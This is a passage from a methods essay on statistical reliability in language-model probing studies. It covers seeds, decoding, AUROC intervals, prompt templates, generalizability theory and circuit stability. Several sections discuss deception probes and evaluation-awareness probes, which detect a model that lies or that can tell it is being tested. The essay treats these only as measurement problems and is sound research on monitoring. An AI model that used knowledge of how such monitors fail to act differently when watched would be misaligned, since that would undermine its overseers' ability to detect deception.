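*Against the Resampling Account of Replication* (Matarese, 2022) defends the distinction between direct replication, which repeats the original procedure as closely as possible, and conceptual replication, which tests the same idea with a different procedure. Machery wants to abolish this distinction and calls the notion of conceptual replication confused. Matarese responds that there are deep-rooted reasons for the distinction and that Machery's account is a misleading "semantic shift".

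Direct replications can repeat a flaw in the original design. Psychologists directly replicated a 1956 experiment on cognitive dissonance many times, over decades and in different laboratories, and every replication shared a flaw in its design. Similarly, if every deceptive prompt in the hypothetical study contains the word "pretend", 400 new prompts from the same template will contain it too, and the AUROC will replicate well. Researchers would need prompts that express deception in another way to discover the problem.

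Machery can accept this advice, because he would classify the differently written prompts as an extension and expect extensions to test validity. So the choice of labels makes little difference to P3, which requires researchers to list which parts of the study they treat as sampled and which as fixed. Machery asks for the same thing when he urges experimenters to state the populations they sample from. His critics rightly object that such populations are often vague, and "prompts about deception" is an example. Researchers can reduce the vagueness by publishing the template or instructions they used to write the prompts, so that others can write more.

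### Reproducible methods and unreproducible findings

Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, showed how a study can satisfy P2 and still report a finding that won't last. They distinguish three kinds of reproducibility, using terms from a 2016 paper by Goodman and colleagues:

- **Methods reproducibility** means that running the original code again gives the same results.
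- **Results reproducibility** means that someone who reimplements the method gets statistically similar values.
- **Inferential reproducibility** means that a different experimental set-up leads to the same conclusion.

Fixing a seed makes a run repeatable, but it can also narrow the conclusion, because the result may hold only for that seed.

To measure the effect, they trained ten well-known image classifiers ten times on each of six datasets, with a seed that set both the starting weights and the order of the training data. They then imitated common practice by picking one of the ten runs at random for each classifier and ranking the classifiers by accuracy, and repeated this 1,000 times for each dataset. The ranking often depended on which runs they picked, especially on the easiest datasets, where the classifiers' error rates were close together. It was more stable on CIFAR-100, a harder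 dataset. A researcher with only one run per classifier could not tell whether the ranking was stable.

The experiment concerns training, so it doesn't measure how much a probe score varies. Bouthillier and colleagues' distinction between a model and an instance is more useful for probing. They use "model" to mean an architecture together with its training procedure, and "instance" to mean one set of trained weights. They argue that science is mainly concerned with models, and that conclusions limited to a single instance are "very weak".

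This judgment seems too harsh for today's language models. Few people cared about one trained copy of an image classifier in 2019, since anyone could train another. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is also a single instance, but many people use those same weights. A probe that detects deception in that instance can be valuable to anyone who deploys the model, even if a second training run would have needed a different probe. The paper acknowledges that practitioners may care most about the instance they use. However, testing one instance doesn't justify conclusions about the architecture, the training method or language models generally.

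Inference-only results can also be reproducible under one setup but change under another. *There Is No Neutral Harness* used greedy decoding, and two runs of its analysis gave byte-identical output. Yet one model's accuracy ranged from 31% to 89% depending on the prompt format, the order of the options and the scoring method.

### Seeds already fixed in the weights

A study that downloads a model doesn't draw a fine-tuning or pretraining seed, so these seeds don't violate P1. They matter for P3 if the claim extends beyond the downloaded weights.

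Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured the effect of the fine-tuning seed under greedy decoding. They trained a 35B model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, which determined the starting weights of the added parameters and the order of the training data. They tested all three versions on the same 1,000 questions.

| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy | Score on logic questions | Responses without the requested answer line | Median length of reasoning |
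|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% | 152 words |

The standard deviation of the accuracy is 4.4 percentage points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the error from testing on a particular set of 1,000 questions at ±3.4 points, and conclude that training variation is about twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, as is usual, the standard error is 1.7 points and the ratio is about 2.5.

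Three runs can't establish that ratio with any precision. The authors also report a 95% interval for the standard deviation of 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the ratio could be anywhere from a little over 1 to about 16. One failure in three runs is compatible with a failure rate of 1% or 90%, so it can't confirm the authors' suggestion that roughly one run in three fails badly. The result does show that changing only the fine-tuning seed can move the accuracy by more than seven points.

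They also calculated how many seeds they would need to detect a difference Δ between two training recipes, with a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting it:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With σ = 4.4, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40. The researchers lacked the resources for either, so they withdrew five conclusions they had already written. They kept one comparison between recipes because it drew on 15 separately trained models. Its effect was 6.9 points, smaller than the 7.7-point range between the three seeds, but across that many models the pattern would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0008).

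Whether a probing study needs more than one fine-tuning seed depends on its claim. One seed is enough for a claim about the seed-43 model itself, but a claim that training on Greek text weakens the model's representation of logic needs several, because seeds 42 and 44 would probably give another answer. Even the labels for a probe of correct answers would differ across the three versions. Researchers who train models can report the sources of variation separately. *Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) averages over three training seeds and reports the spread between them separately from the spread between evaluation seeds.

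Pretraining seeds are harder to study because few developers release the same model trained several times. The Pythia family of small language models is an exception. In 2025 Sean Trott compared nine Pythia seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. He studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier positions, and focused on those that attend to the previous token. These heads developed at similar stages of training across seeds, but their location in the network was less consistent.

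The study provides only indirect evidence about an 8B model's activations, because its models are tiny and it examines attention heads rather than probe directions. It does suggest that "some head does this" is a safer generalisation than "a head in layer 5 does this". Researchers can't expect a probe direction to carry over between models trained from different starting weights, because the models have no shared coordinate system. The 57th entry of an activation in one model has no special relation to the 57th entry in the other, so researchers have to fit a new probe in each model and compare the scores.

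### A standard deviation of zero

Suppose the researchers in the hypothetical study run their greedy pipeline under five decoding seeds with a fixed data split and report an AUROC of 0.85 ± 0.00. The standard deviation is zero because the decoding seed can't affect the score. A 95% interval computed from it would run from 0.85 to 0.85, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Testing on 400 new prompts would almost certainly give a different AUROC. A common approximation puts the standard error from the choice of prompts at about 0.019, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.81 to 0.89.

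The same mistake is harder to notice when researchers pool the runs. Five runs of 400 prompts make 2,000 rows, but the last 1,600 are copies of the first 400. Software that treats the rows as independent, an error ecologists call pseudoreplication, will divide the standard error by √5 and shrink the interval to about 0.83 to 0.87.

A standard deviation can also be zero, or close to it, because the scores have reached the top of the scale. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three versions, the share of Greek letters in the reasoning was 1.00 every time. They point out that low variance at a maximum is "partly definitional", and consider the length of the reasoning better evidence of stability because it could vary. Lu and colleagues' probe for a 14B model also scored 1.000 on 48 items in the main run, so no other seed could have scored higher. A coarse scale can hide changes even below the maximum.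 Three probes that each miss eight of 48 items have identical accuracies and a standard deviation of zero, even if they miss different items. Comparing the runs item by item would show whether they do.

Bootstrap intervals have a related problem when the data contain almost no disagreement. *There Is No Neutral Harness* compared neighbouring models on a leaderboard, using only the questions that both answered consistently under every set-up. In five of the 11 pairs, the two models' results were identical on every question, so every bootstrap resample gives a difference of zero. In four other pairs, the models differed on one question. About 37% of resamples leave out that question and also give a difference of zero. The rest all favour the same model, so the lower end of the interval is zero. The paper notes that this happens "by construction rather than by evidence", and relies on the counts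 of differing questions instead.

Zero observed events can still be informative if each trial could have turned out differently. Kirouane and Petrocheilos examined 1,000 reasoning traces that a model produced in response to Greek questions before fine-tuning, and none was in Greek. With a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no event in *n* independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, or 0.3% for 1,000 trials. Five reruns of a deterministic pipeline count as a single trial in this calculation.

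The only proper use of zero spread across repeated seeds is to support P1 and P2. A paper could report that changing all seeds left the AUROC of 0.85 identical to the last digit, and then give an interval over prompts as the measure of uncertainty.

### Greedy text and sampled behaviour

Another objection is that a greedy run, even if it is repeatable, may be the wrong run to study. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible texts, and greedy decoding produces only one of them. Most chat services sample their replies, so users see texts that a greedy-only study doesn't cover.

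Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily produce the most probable text. Suppose a model starts its answer with "A" with probability 0.6 and "B" with probability 0.4. After "A", it has five equally likely continuations, so each complete text has a probability of 0.12. After "B", one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that complete text has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with "A" and produces a text that is a third as likely as the most probable one.

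The objection is strongest for rare behaviour. If a model gives a harmful reply to some prompt 1% of the time, greedy decoding will probably produce a harmless one, and the same one on every rerun. Researchers would need about 300 sampled replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply.

The same applies to probes that predict how well the model will do on a task. Greedy decoding gives each problem a single label, right or wrong, while sampling gives it a success rate. Even many attempts may not settle whether that rate is zero. Deshmukh and colleagues define a problem as hard for a model if 16 attempts at temperature 0.8 all fail, but a problem the model solves 5% of the time has a 44% chance of meeting this definition. They found that further sampling on their hard problems occasionally produced correct answers. Testing how well a probe fitted on greedy labels predicts these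 success rates therefore requires sampled attempts.

The objection doesn't apply to a probe that reads the last token of the prompt and takes its labels from the prompt. The model computes these activations before decoding begins, so they are the same under greedy decoding, at temperature 0.8, or with no decoding at all. The hypothetical study uses such a probe. The objection also doesn't apply when the system under study will itself run at temperature 0, as an automated classifier might.

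If the answer is a single token, researchers can learn about sampled behaviour without drawing samples, because one deterministic pass gives the probability of every possible answer. Lu and colleagues tested their models' behaviour in a similar way, by comparing the probabilities of two candidate answers. For longer answers, there are far too many possible texts to compute the probability of each, so researchers have to sample.

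### Cases where determinism suffices and where it does not

The table assumes that the pipeline repeats and that the probe measures what its authors say it does.

| Claim | Does determinism suffice? | Reason, or what the study still needs |
|---|---|---|
| This pipeline gives 0.85 on these 400 prompts with this split | Yes | The claim covers only fixed factors |
| This checkpoint's probe would score about 0.85 on new prompts of the same kind | Yes, with an interval over prompts | The prompts are the random factor, and the study sampled 400 of them |
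| At least one 8B model has activations from which a linear probe can recover this concept | Yes, with an interval that excludes guessing | One example proves that something exists |
| This model answers "yes" to this prompt with probability 0.7 | Yes | The model's output probabilities give the answer directly |
| The AUROC is 0.85, from one random split of a small dataset | No | Several splits, or a test of each item with a probe fitted on the rest |
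| The AUROC is 0.85, from a probe whose training stopped early | No | Several probe seeds, or a penalised probe fitted to convergence |
| This model almost never gives a harmful reply at temperature 0.8 | No | Many sampled replies per prompt |
| This fine-tuning method removes the concept from the activations | No | Several fine-tuning seeds |
| Models of this architecture represent the concept in layer 14 | No | Several pretraining seeds |
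| 8B chat models represent the concept | No | Several models, preferably from different developers |

Refitting a probe on 20 splits takes minutes, but most people who write probing papers lack the resources to pretrain an 8B model several times. They can instead limit the claim to the checkpoint they tested, or refit the probe in models that other developers have already released.

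## Variation from test items, prompt wording and pipeline choices

The hypothetical study's AUROC of 0.85 repeats exactly when rerun on its own 400 prompts. Another team testing the same model would choose different test items, word its prompts differently and process the activations in its own way. Each of these differences can change the score, and greedy decoding does not reduce any of them.

### Sampling error from 400 prompts

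The interval of 0.81 to 0.89 for new prompts comes from a formula that Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, presented to radiologists who wanted to know how much an AUROC varies between samples of patients. For a true AUROC of θ, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_+ - 1)(Q_1 - \theta^2) + (n_- - 1)(Q_2 - \theta^2)}{n_+ n_-}}$$

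*Q*₁ is the chance that two random positive cases both score above one random negative case. *Q*₂ is the chance that one random positive case scores above two random negative cases. The formula includes both because the 40,000 pairs are not independent. For example, a single negative prompt with an unusually high score affects 200 pairs.

Researchers can estimate *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ from the individual scores or use the approximations

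$$Q_1 \approx \frac{\theta}{2-\theta}, \qquad Q_2 \approx \frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}$$

For θ = 0.85 these give 0.739 and 0.781, and the standard error is 0.019. Treating the 40,000 pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.002, about a tenth as large. Halving the standard error takes roughly four times as many prompts.

The formula applies to a probe that is already fitted. It leaves out the variation from fitting the probe on other prompts, so the interval of 0.81 to 0.89 is slightly too narrow even if the researchers wrote every prompt independently.

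### Prompts built from templates

Many test sets contain far fewer independent prompts than rows. Suppose the researchers wrote 40 templates and filled each one with ten different names or topics. Fillings of one template share most of their words, so the probe will tend to give them similar scores. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this similarity as the share of the variance in scores that lies between templates. With *m* fillings per template, the variance of an average grows by a factor called the design effect:

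$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With ten fillings and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 400 prompts give about as much information as 400/5.5 = 73 independent ones, and the standard error grows by a factor of √5.5, from 0.019 to 0.046.

| Correlation within a template | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent prompts | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
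| 0 | 1 | 400 | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 211 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 143 | 0.79 to 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 73 | 0.76 to 0.94 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 0.73 to 0.97 |

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most intraclass correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.20, but the clusters it describes are groups of students, who differ from one another much more than ten fillings of one sentence do. Even a low correlation matters when clusters are large. In an example from *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a correlation of 0.01 with 1,000 observations per cluster more than triples the standard error, and a language model can easily write 1,000 fillings for a template.

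The design effect is exact for averages but only approximate for an AUROC. The approximation is most accurate when all the fillings of a template have the same label. If each template instead has five fillings with the concept and five without, a template that raises all ten scores improves the AUROC through its positive cases and lowers it through its negative ones, and the two effects largely cancel. Pairing the fillings this way therefore makes the AUROC more precise without adding test items.

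A clustered bootstrap avoids having to guess the correlation:

1. Draw 40 templates at random from the 40, with replacement. If each template has only one label, draw the positive and negative templates separately.
2. Keep all ten fillings of each drawn template, and include them twice if the template was drawn twice.
3. Compute the AUROC on the resulting 400 rows.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the values.

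An ordinary bootstrap draws individual prompts, so almost every resample includes prompts from all 40 templates. It therefore can't show how the score would change if the researchers had written other templates. *Within-Cluster Resampling Methods for Clustered Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Data* describes an alternative to the clustered bootstrap, which is to draw one observation per cluster, compute the AUROC and average over many such draws. Cleveland Clinic's *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* provides code for another alternative, which Obuchowski published in 1997.

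The data also has to be split by template. If fillings of one template appear in both the fitting and the test data, the score measures performance on new fillings of templates used in fitting rather than on new templates, and bootstrapping the test scores cannot correct for that.

The psychologist Herbert Clark called this problem the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. Suppose researchers ask 50 volunteers to read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and find that the volunteers read the nouns faster. If the researchers calculate the error only from differences between volunteers, their result applies to new volunteers reading the same 40 words. A conclusion about nouns and verbs in general also has to account for the uncertainty from the choice of words, which recruiting more volunteers would not reduce. In the terms of the previous section, the researchers have treated the words as a fixed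 factor instead of a random one.

### Generalizability theory

A probing study can have several random factors, such as the items, the wording around them and the model. Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement. Researchers can use it to estimate how much each factor (a "facet" in the theory) contributes to the variance of a score, and then to predict how reliable the score would be with more levels of any factor.

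*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the method with simulated data. Three language models rate 120 written requests by learners of English, using four wordings of the same instructions, and repeat every rating five times. Differences between the learners' responses, which the ratings are meant to measure, account for 67.5% of the variance. Differences in how the models rank the responses account for another 9.5%, and differences between repeated runs account for at most 6.7%.

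The generalizability coefficient summarises such results as

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{object}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{object}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The object of measurement here is the learner's response, and the error includes everything that would change the ranking of responses under other wordings, models or runs. A coefficient of 1 means that changing any of these would leave the ranking the same. A related coefficient also counts errors that raise or lower all scores together, and is the right one when the level of a score matters.

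In Kishore's example, repeated runs of one model with one wording have an agreement of 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Yet the generalizability coefficient of a single rating is only 0.74. Five runs raise it to 0.78, and by the same formula an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.80. Four ratings spread over two wordings and two models reach 0.88. The data are simulated, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic but can't be used to estimate the size of the effects in real models. They show why repeatability is a poor guide to reliability when other factors, such as wording and model, are not varied.

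Kishore also warns that reliable ratings can be systematically wrong. The simulated models all favour longer responses, and because they share this bias, it counts as part of the signal.

### When the framing decides the result

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applied the theory to probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. The usual probe is the difference between the model's mean activation on items whose framing announces an evaluation and its mean activation on items whose framing describes ordinary use. Researchers score each model by how well this direction separates a different set of prompts, then compare the scores across models. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models score higher, and each had used only one of the many possible ways to announce an evaluation.

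Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings and paired them in all 36 combinations. The text inside the framings was byte-identical. In the main design, Noël used four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and scored every direction on the same 400 test prompts. The score is the largest |AUROC − 0.5| in any layer, so a score of 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3.

The three rows below share an evaluation framing in which human supervisors watch the session live. Only the deployment framing differs.

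| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent halfway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A request to a production server | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using only the first pair would report that evaluation awareness grows with model size, while one using only the third would report that it shrinks. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. The smallest model ranked first under 11 pairs and the largest under 14.

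The directions also depended on the framing. Noël compared them by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of framings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

#### Why more items barely help

For *k* framings and *n* blocks of items, the generalizability coefficient is

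$$E\rho^2(k,n) = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{mf}^2/k + \sigma_{mi}^2/n + \sigma_{res}^2/(kn)}$$

Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models after averaging over framings and items. $\sigma_{mf}^2$ measures how much the differences between models change with the framing, $\sigma_{mi}^2$ measures how much they change with the items, and $\sigma_{res}^2$ is the remaining variance. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the total variance in the scores.

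With one framing and one block of items, the coefficient is 0.018. Noël found that adding items without limit raises it only to 0.021, while adding framings without limit raises it to 0.541. With $\sigma_m^2$ set to 1, these results are consistent with values of about 46 for $\sigma_{mf}^2$, 3.4 for $\sigma_{mi}^2$ and 5 for $\sigma_{res}^2$.

| Design | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One framing, one block | 1 / (1 + 46 + 3.4 + 5) | 0.018 |
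| One framing, unlimited blocks | 1 / (1 + 46) | 0.021 |
| Unlimited framings, four blocks | 1 / (1 + 3.4/4) | 0.54 |
| Unlimited framings, one block | 1 / (1 + 3.4) | 0.23 |

Adding items does not remove the 46 from the calculation when there is only one framing. The number of items matters again once there are many framings, as the last two rows show.

Noël uses the conventional coefficient of 0.80 as a target. No number of framings reaches it with the existing items and the measured variance between models. About nine framings would be enough if models really differed as much as the published scores do, but that estimate is optimistic because averaging over framings shrank the spread between the four models from 0.102 to 0.023.

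The 36 pairs are also clustered, since they come from only 12 texts. Analysing them as 36 independent draws raises the coefficient for the full design from 0.257 to 0.629.

#### How far the finding reaches

The greatest weakness is that the main design has only four models, all from one family. If two variables are unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation computed from four points is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and +1. The range of −0.988 to +0.939 over 36 framing pairs is therefore what one would expect if there were no trend with model size.

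Noël computed the slopes separately on two halves of the test prompts. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a correction for using half the data, so the differences between framing pairs are not noise from the choice of test prompts. But both halves used the same four models, so the check can't show whether a framing would give the same slope with four other models of those sizes. The results establish that one framing and a handful of models can't settle whether evaluation awareness grows with scale, but not that each framing has its own scaling trend.

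Noël repeated the design with two more model families. The broad pattern held, but the numbers differed a great deal.

| Models | Number of sizes | Range of correlations | Positive correlations | Share of variance between models | Coefficient with one framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

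Noël recalculated the Qwen2.5 coefficient for this comparison with a slightly different method, which is why it is not 0.018. In OLMo-2, larger models score higher with five of the six framing pairs, so a study that used only one pair would usually find the same result.

Another limitation is that Noël wrote the framings for the experiment, and a more varied set will produce more variance. Noël defends the set by noting that both published correlations fall inside its range, but this is weak evidence because the range covers almost every possible correlation.

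This variation may also not all be measurement error. Kishore advises researchers to vary only features that are irrelevant to the concept, since a wording that changes the concept is a different instrument. A private chat and an agent's task differ in more than wording, and a model might represent "this is a test" differently in each. Either way, a score from one framing supports a claim only about that framing. A broader claim requires testing more framings, and Noël notes that treating one sampled framing as the only one repeats Clark's fallacy.

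The 0.8% describes comparisons between models. If four models are nearly equal on some property, differences between them will account for little variance however good the probe is. For a claim about a single checkpoint, the spread in AUROC across framings is more useful. In the first table, the 7B model's score ranged from 0.130 to 0.217 depending on the deployment framing. That difference of almost 0.09 is more than four times the standard error of 0.019 in the hypothetical study.

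### Framing effects within one model

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured the effect of prompt wording with the model held fixed. They built deception probes for Gemma 2 9B from pairs of system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. The default pair instructs the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. The same factual statement follows either prompt as the model's reply, and they trained the probe to identify from the activations which prompt preceded the statement. They excluded the statement's last five tokens, so the probe can't simply detect whether the statement is false.

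Researchers trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of system prompts, factual statements, layers and tokens, and calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained. They then repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements used for fitting | 2.5% | 4.5% |
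| Tokens the probe reads | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The results agree closely across two models of very different sizes, so they are unlikely to be peculiar to Gemma. But the percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. They tried only three layers on Gemma, all in the middle or later part of the model, and including the earliest layers would probably have raised the share due to layer. The prompts, by contrast, range from white lies to forgery and include seven pairs about behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking. If those pairs went into the analysis, some of the 70.6% comes from probes built for something other than deception.

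Natarajan and colleagues attribute the differences between prompts to there being several kinds of deception, with each prompt targeting one of them. On a dataset where models lie under pressure about facts they know, the default prompt pair had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, while a pair about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. They found the best pair for each dataset by looking at the test results, which tends to overstate that pair's performance. However, when they chose the best of 16 pairs on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, against 6% by chance, so at least part of the difference between prompts is systematic.

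Studies of model outputs, rather than activations, show that the size of framing effects depends heavily on the task. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) moved the instruction away from the text that a model had to classify. Accuracy fell by 6 to 47 percentage points in all ten combinations of five models and two short classification tasks. On two reasoning benchmarks, the same change raised or lowered accuracy by at most about six points.

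In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, using five question formats. Of the variance that distinguished models, 87.6% depended on the format. Hung estimates that reaching a coefficient of 0.80 would take about 38 formats. In contrast, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three common prompting strategies and reports that the prompt contributed little variance relative to other sources.

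Because these results differ so much, researchers have to measure the framing effect in a new probing study rather than assume a value for it. Six to ten framings are a reasonable start. Kishore suggests that many because estimates from three or four wordings are extremely imprecise. In the simulated example, the 95% interval for the variance between four wordings ran from 0.016 to 0.996.

### Pipeline choices

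Two teams using the same prompts and model can still get different scores because papers rarely describe every step between the text and the AUROC. Noël wrote 12 versions of a published probing method, all consistent with its description. They differed, for example, in which layers they searched for the best score, whether they dropped tokens that contain only spaces, and whether they shortened long prompts. In an analysis that added version as a factor, it accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. The 0.8% for the models came from a separate analysis, so the two percentages are not shares of the same total.

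Some of these choices are easy to miss. During the project, saving the prompts to a spreadsheet file and reading them back changed the line-ending characters. The tokenizer then split the text differently, and one of the main correlations changed sign. Either version of the file would have given the same results on every run.

Scoring code can have an even larger effect when labels come from generated answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee's five main models scored 71–90% on a multiple-choice science benchmark, but their measured accuracy fell to 10–20% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The scorer accepted an answer only if the reply, or its last line, began with the correct letter, and the letter often appeared elsewhere in replies with reasoning. Changing only the scorer recovered most of the lost accuracy. With 500 questions per model, a probe trained on the original scores to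 predict correctness would have had a few hundred wrong labels.

Pipeline variation is easier to deal with than framing variation. If researchers publish their code and data files, others can run the same pipeline, which makes the pipeline a fixed factor. In Noël's analysis, the coefficient was 0.526 with the pipeline held fixed and 0.041 when the claim also had to hold for the other versions of the pipeline. Publishing the code doesn't show that the chosen version is the best, so it is still worth trying a few reasonable alternatives and reporting the range of results.

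### Exact causal scores that vary between inputs

The choice of test items affects causal experiments as well as probes. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) studies circuit discovery, the search for the few connections inside a model that produce a particular behaviour. In one of its tasks, a model reads a sentence that gives a starting year and has to predict a later end year.

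To measure how much a connection matters, researchers run the model on a normal input and on a corrupted one. They then rerun the normal input while replacing the value that passes through the connection with its value from the corrupted run. The causal score is the resulting change in the output:

$$S = Y(x, M(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, M(x))$$

*Y* is the output measure, *x* is the normal input, and *M* is the value that passes through the connection. With fixed weights and a fixed pair of inputs, the calculation involves no random sampling and has one exact answer.

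Méloux and colleagues computed these exact scores for every connection in GPT-2 small. Across inputs of the same kind, the standard deviation of a connection's score was often close to half its mean. Averaging over 100 such inputs would reduce the standard error to about 5% of the mean. Exact scores take too long to compute for larger models, so most researchers use a faster approximation based on gradients. With that approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

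Instability grows when researchers turn the averages into a circuit, because a small change in a score near the cutoff can add or remove a connection. Méloux and colleagues rediscovered each circuit on 100 bootstrap resamples of the data, and did the same with newly generated datasets and with reworded prompts. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one.

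| Task | Model | Bootstrap resamples | New datasets | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
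| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |

The average overlap was 0.561 for bootstrap resamples, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for reworded prompts. The paper concludes that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than to sampling noise. That is doubtful, because new datasets of the same size also contain sampling noise and should vary about as much as bootstrap resamples. The gap between 0.561 and 0.790 suggests that the experiments differed in some other way, perhaps in dataset size.

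Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under the bootstrap is at least 0.8. Only one of the eight combinations in the table reaches this threshold. It is strict for small circuits, since two six-connection circuits that share five connections have an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71.

The layer that a probing study reports as best can also depend on the test items. When Noël resampled the items behind one published result, the best layer typically ranged over about a quarter of the model's layers, and in the worst case over 83% of them. A claim that "layer 14 represents the concept" therefore needs a bootstrap of the layer choice as well as an interval for the AUROC.

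### One interval for items and framings

If the researchers in the hypothetical study want to claim that the probe works for other framings, their interval has to include that source of variation. Suppose the AUROC has a standard deviation of $s_f$ across framings, and they average over *k* of them. Leaving out smaller terms, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{items}}^2 + \frac{s_f^2}{k}}$$

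If $s_f$ is 0.03, an invented but plausible value, and the items are independent, one framing gives a standard error of 0.036 and an interval of 0.78 to 0.92. Using ten framings with the same 400 items reduces the standard error to 0.022 and narrows the interval to 0.81 to 0.89, if the average AUROC is still 0.85. This takes 4,000 passes through the model instead of 400, which is still little compute for an 8B model on one GPU. If the items come from templates, the clustered standard error should replace $\mathrm{SE}_{\text{items}}$.

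Noël recommends reporting the score for every framing, not just the average, so readers can see whether one framing gives different results from the rest. A study with only one framing can't estimate $s_f$, and its claim should specify that framing.

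## Controls that a high probe score must beat

The probe in the hypothetical study has an interval of 0.81 to 0.89, so it clearly beats 0.5 on prompts of the same kind. But 0.5 is what a classifier with no information about the labels would score, and many pipelines would score higher even if the model had never learned the concept. The probe may have memorised which words go with which label. Any network of the same shape, trained or not, may pass enough of the wording through to its last layer for a probe to predict the labels. The two kinds of prompt may differ in format, or the researchers may have tried 32 layers and reported the best one.

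A control puts a number on one of these explanations, which the researchers can then compare with 0.85.

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe learned the labelling by itself | Shuffled labels, or a control task |
| Training did not create the structure | The same architecture with random weights |
| The prompts differ in wording, length or format | A classifier that sees only the text |
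| The researchers picked the best layer | The same pick, made in every run of the control |
| The model does not use the information | Ablation, with a check that it removed the information |

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and rerun the pipeline. A probe fitted to shuffled labels learns nothing that helps it predict the held-out ones, so its AUROC should average 0.5 across shuffles. A clearly higher average means the held-out labels have leaked into the fitting, for instance because the researchers used all 400 labels to choose which activation entries to keep.

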